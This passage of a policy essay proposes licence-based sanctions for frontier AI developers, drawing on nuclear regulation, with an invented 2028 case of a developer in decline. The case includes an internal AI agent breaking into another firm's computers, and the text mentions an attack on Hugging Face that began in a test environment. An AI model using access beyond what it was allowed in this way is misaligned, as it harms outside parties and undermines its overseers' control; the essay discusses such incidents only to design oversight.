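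Anthropic has voluntarily adopted such a rule for the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI starts to improve itself rapidly. Over those six generations, Anthropic's rule would add 84 days, and Amodei's proposed law would add 12 to 18 months.

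Even a longer wait would be hard to police. Suppose an engineer uses the new model to fix a program that handles training data, and the fix closes a security hole but also speeds up the next training run. An inspector would need access to the company's records of what its staff asked the model to do.

Blocking a release does little harm to the public because nobody depends on the product yet. But it would not have prevented July's attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test environment. Stopping an existing service does the most harm to bystanders and should be a last resort. Even then, the regulator could often disable one function, such as a model's ability to act on other computers, and leave the rest running.

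Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the same separation in a much more drastic plan. Their proposed international agreement would halt dangerous advances but keep current, safe applications available.

### Why stopping the next step is more credible

A threat deters a developer only if the regulator would carry it out. Suppose the hypothetical developer's next model would raise its revenue of $50 billion a year by a fifth.

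| Order lasting 30 days | Sales the developer loses | Effect on existing customers |
|---|---|---|
| Close all services | About $4.1 billion | They lose the service |
| Delay the next model | About $820 million | They keep what they have |

The second order is still a serious penalty, but the regulator could impose it without hospitals and banks lobbying for the developer. It can also put the burden of proof on the company. The regulator would have to prove danger to close a running service against a company's will, but if the licence requires permission for each major training run, the company has to show that it is ready, as the owner of a shut reactor does.

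*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gradual way to reach that point. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier runs, later submit a structured argument that each run is acceptably safe, and perhaps eventually need advance approval.

The power to block or stop a training run has weaknesses that its nuclear counterpart lacks. Anyone connected to the grid can tell that a large reactor has stopped, but a training run looks much like other computing, so the regulator would need access to the data centres. A company that expects a refusal might start the run early or call it an experiment. Stopping one developer also helps its competitors, and if they are less careful, the public may be no safer. This is a good reason to hold every licensee to the same conditions rather than excuse whichever company is ahead.

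### What to settle before anything goes wrong

If the licence fixes in advance what triggers a sanction, officials cannot postpone a decision for years, as the NRC did under the Watch List. Developers also know what to avoid, whereas the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models gave them no such guidance. But fixed triggers also encourage companies to game them. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a rule penalising a company for discovering a dangerous ability would give it a reason not to look.

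The better triggers are failures that a company can't avoid by not looking for problems, such as a missed test or an overdue repair. The regulator should be free to act without a trigger or to decline to act after one, but in either case it should have to publish its reasons.

Parekh compares the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan, who would have the same access as employees, to bank supervisors. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Evaluators who see daily work are harder to fool than inspectors who only visit. Their reports should go to the regulator and the company at the same time, as was done at Millstone.

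Few organisations have the skills to act as verifiers, and those that do may hope for more work from the company they are judging. People who share an office for years also become reluctant to accuse each other. The regulator should therefore choose the verifiers and rotate them. Thomas would fund the industry body through a charge on companies that supply computing power, so that no single developer controls its budget. The same charge could pay the verifiers.

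In September OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Outsiders could not check this condition, because it depended on the company's own confidence. OpenAI later barred frontier models from the internet during training, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A verifier could have tested this specific change before the restart, but OpenAI did not announce the resumption until 23 October, about three weeks after the restart date that Radar Digital gives.

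Written conditions let the company know when it has done enough. But they can become a list of easy tasks, or grow with each new discovery, as they did at Three Mile Island. The regulator should say how it will test each condition, and add new ones only when it finds a serious danger or a cause it had missed.

**Continuity plans.** Regulators could require a developer to keep an older model ready for essential customers, and require those customers to show that they can manage without the newest one. This would make the threat of suspension more credible, because a suspension would hurt fewer people. A plan that nobody has tried may fail, so regulators could also require a yearly exercise in which, for example, a hospital works for a day on the older model. Spare computing capacity is expensive, and the cost is easiest to justify for services that would be dangerous to lose. It would be excessive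 for a company that writes advertisements.

### Who takes charge of a failing developer

New managers can rescue an operator while keeping its staff and equipment, as they did at the Clinton nuclear plant. In AI, most people qualified to replace a developer's managers work for its direct competitors, which would learn the company's secrets. Founders may also control enough votes to resist the change.

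Thomas suggests that employees who approve safety evaluations could need a personal licence. A regulator could withdraw one person's licence far more easily than close a company. But the company might let a safety officer take the blame and keep the executive who set an impossible deadline. The company's licence should also make a named executive personally answerable.

Temporary public control would matter if a developer went bankrupt, or if its owners refused to secure its models. As with a reactor taken over under section 188, the government would be short of qualified staff. It would also have a powerful model that it might want to use for surveillance or war. The law should therefore limit the government to guarding the weights and keeping essential services running, and bar it from training new models or using the existing ones for its own purposes. Control should end after 90 days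 unless a court extends it.

Designing sanctions also means deciding who can overrule the regulator. Canada's Parliament did so over the NRU reactor because patients needed its isotopes. Elected politicians have a legitimate claim to weigh such needs, but a rich developer can also persuade them that the country urgently needs its next model. Thomas points out that the US president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so a regulator's formal independence offers little protection. Thomas would rely on a private board that only its own members could remove. This would protect the board from the president, but also make it harder to correct if the industry captured it.

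An override for existing services is easier to defend than one for training, because patients and businesses may suffer immediately if a service stops. The law could let a minister restore a service for 30 days if the minister publishes the reasons with the regulator's objections attached. Anything longer would require a vote of the legislature. Nobody below the legislature should be able to restart a training run that the regulator has stopped. The president might still dismiss the regulator, but would have to do so in public.

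### An invented developer in decline

Suppose the developer with $50 billion in revenue holds a licence with these terms:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| More than 20 serious security faults open for over 30 days | Verifiers inspect within ten days |
| Another breach within six months | Binding commitments, with dates |
| A missed commitment | No new training run, and no use of the newest model in capability research |
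| A serious incident reported after more than 72 hours | No unsupervised internal use of the newest model |
| Continuing serious harm from a released model | Limits on that service |

Using a model inside the company before finishing its safety tests also counts as a breach. In 2028 the company starts to slip.

| Date | Event | Regulator's response | How the company could talk it out of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
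| 3 April | The company reports 34 overdue faults. | It sends verifiers by 13 April. | "We found more because we looked harder." |
| 12 May | Staff start using a new model with 3 of its 11 safety tests unfinished. | It orders the company to finish the tests by 15 June and cut overdue faults to 15 by 15 August. | "Those tests are out of date, and we have better ones." |
| 15 August | The tests are complete. The company reports 14 overdue faults, but verifiers count 27 because managers had relabelled 13 as minor. | It refuses permission for a training run due on 1 September and bars the new model from capability research. | "A rival will overtake us, and we have already paid for the chips." |
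| 13 September | The company reports that one of its internal agents broke into another firm's computers 96 hours earlier. | It stops all unsupervised internal use of the model. The public service, which runs on an older model, continues. | "The agent did no damage, and we need it to repair the fault." |
| 10 October | Verifiers confirm 14 overdue faults and a repair that would have stopped the break-in. | It keeps training on hold until the count has stayed at or below 15 for 30 days. | "We have met the target, so waiting achieves nothing." |
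| 9 November | The count has stayed down. | It permits the training run but keeps the verifiers for six months. | "You trust us again, so the verifiers can leave." |

Some of the company's arguments are reasonable. It may have searched harder in the spring, and verifiers could check this by comparing when the faults arose. In May, its own tests may be better, and the regulator should accept them if outside experts agree before staff use the model. The October request for an early restart is weaker, because managers had already disguised the count once.

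August is the most dangerous time for the regulator, because the company might offer to start the training run on 1 September and finish the repairs by October, just as FirstEnergy offered to run Davis-Besse a little cooler for seven more weeks. The offer sounds reasonable, and nobody has been hurt yet. But once the run had started, the regulator would have to justify interrupting it while the company was spending millions of dollars a day on an unfinished model. A quiet compromise would be harder if the refusal could be waived only by a published decision.

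The run starts 69 days late. If the next model would have earned an extra $10 billion a year, the delay costs about $1.9 billion, while existing services continue to bring in about $137 million a day. The loss is large enough to get the board's attention, but the company would still have enough money to guard its weights.

If verifiers still count more than 15 overdue faults on 1 January 2029, the regulator could order the board to replace the executive responsible for security. If the new executive had made no progress by 1 July, the regulator could permanently withdraw permission to train new models but leave the rest of the licence in force, much as the owner of a closed US reactor keeps a licence to possess the plant. The company would still have to guard its weights and could serve its existing customers. Without new models, it would gradually lose those customers, which would give them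 time to switch and the regulator time to find someone else to guard the weights.
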